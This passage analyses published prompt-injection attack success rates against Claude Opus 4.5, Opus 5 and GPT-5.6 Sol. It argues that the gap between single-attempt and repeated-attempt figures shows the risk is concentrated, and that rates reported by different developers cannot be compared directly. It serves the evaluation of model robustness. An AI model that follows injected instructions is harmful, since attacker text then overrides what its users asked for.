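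Comparing the success rates for one attempt and for many shows how concentrated the risk is. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent and every target equally vulnerable, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The shortfall at 100 attempts suggests that a sizeable group of targets was much harder to attack than the rest.

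Figures from different developers are harder to compare, even with the same number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also for 15 attempts. The attacks, safeguards or model versions may have differed. Until someone tests Opus 5 and Astra under the same conditions, readers can't tell from their rates of 2.0% and 8.5% how much safer one is than the other.
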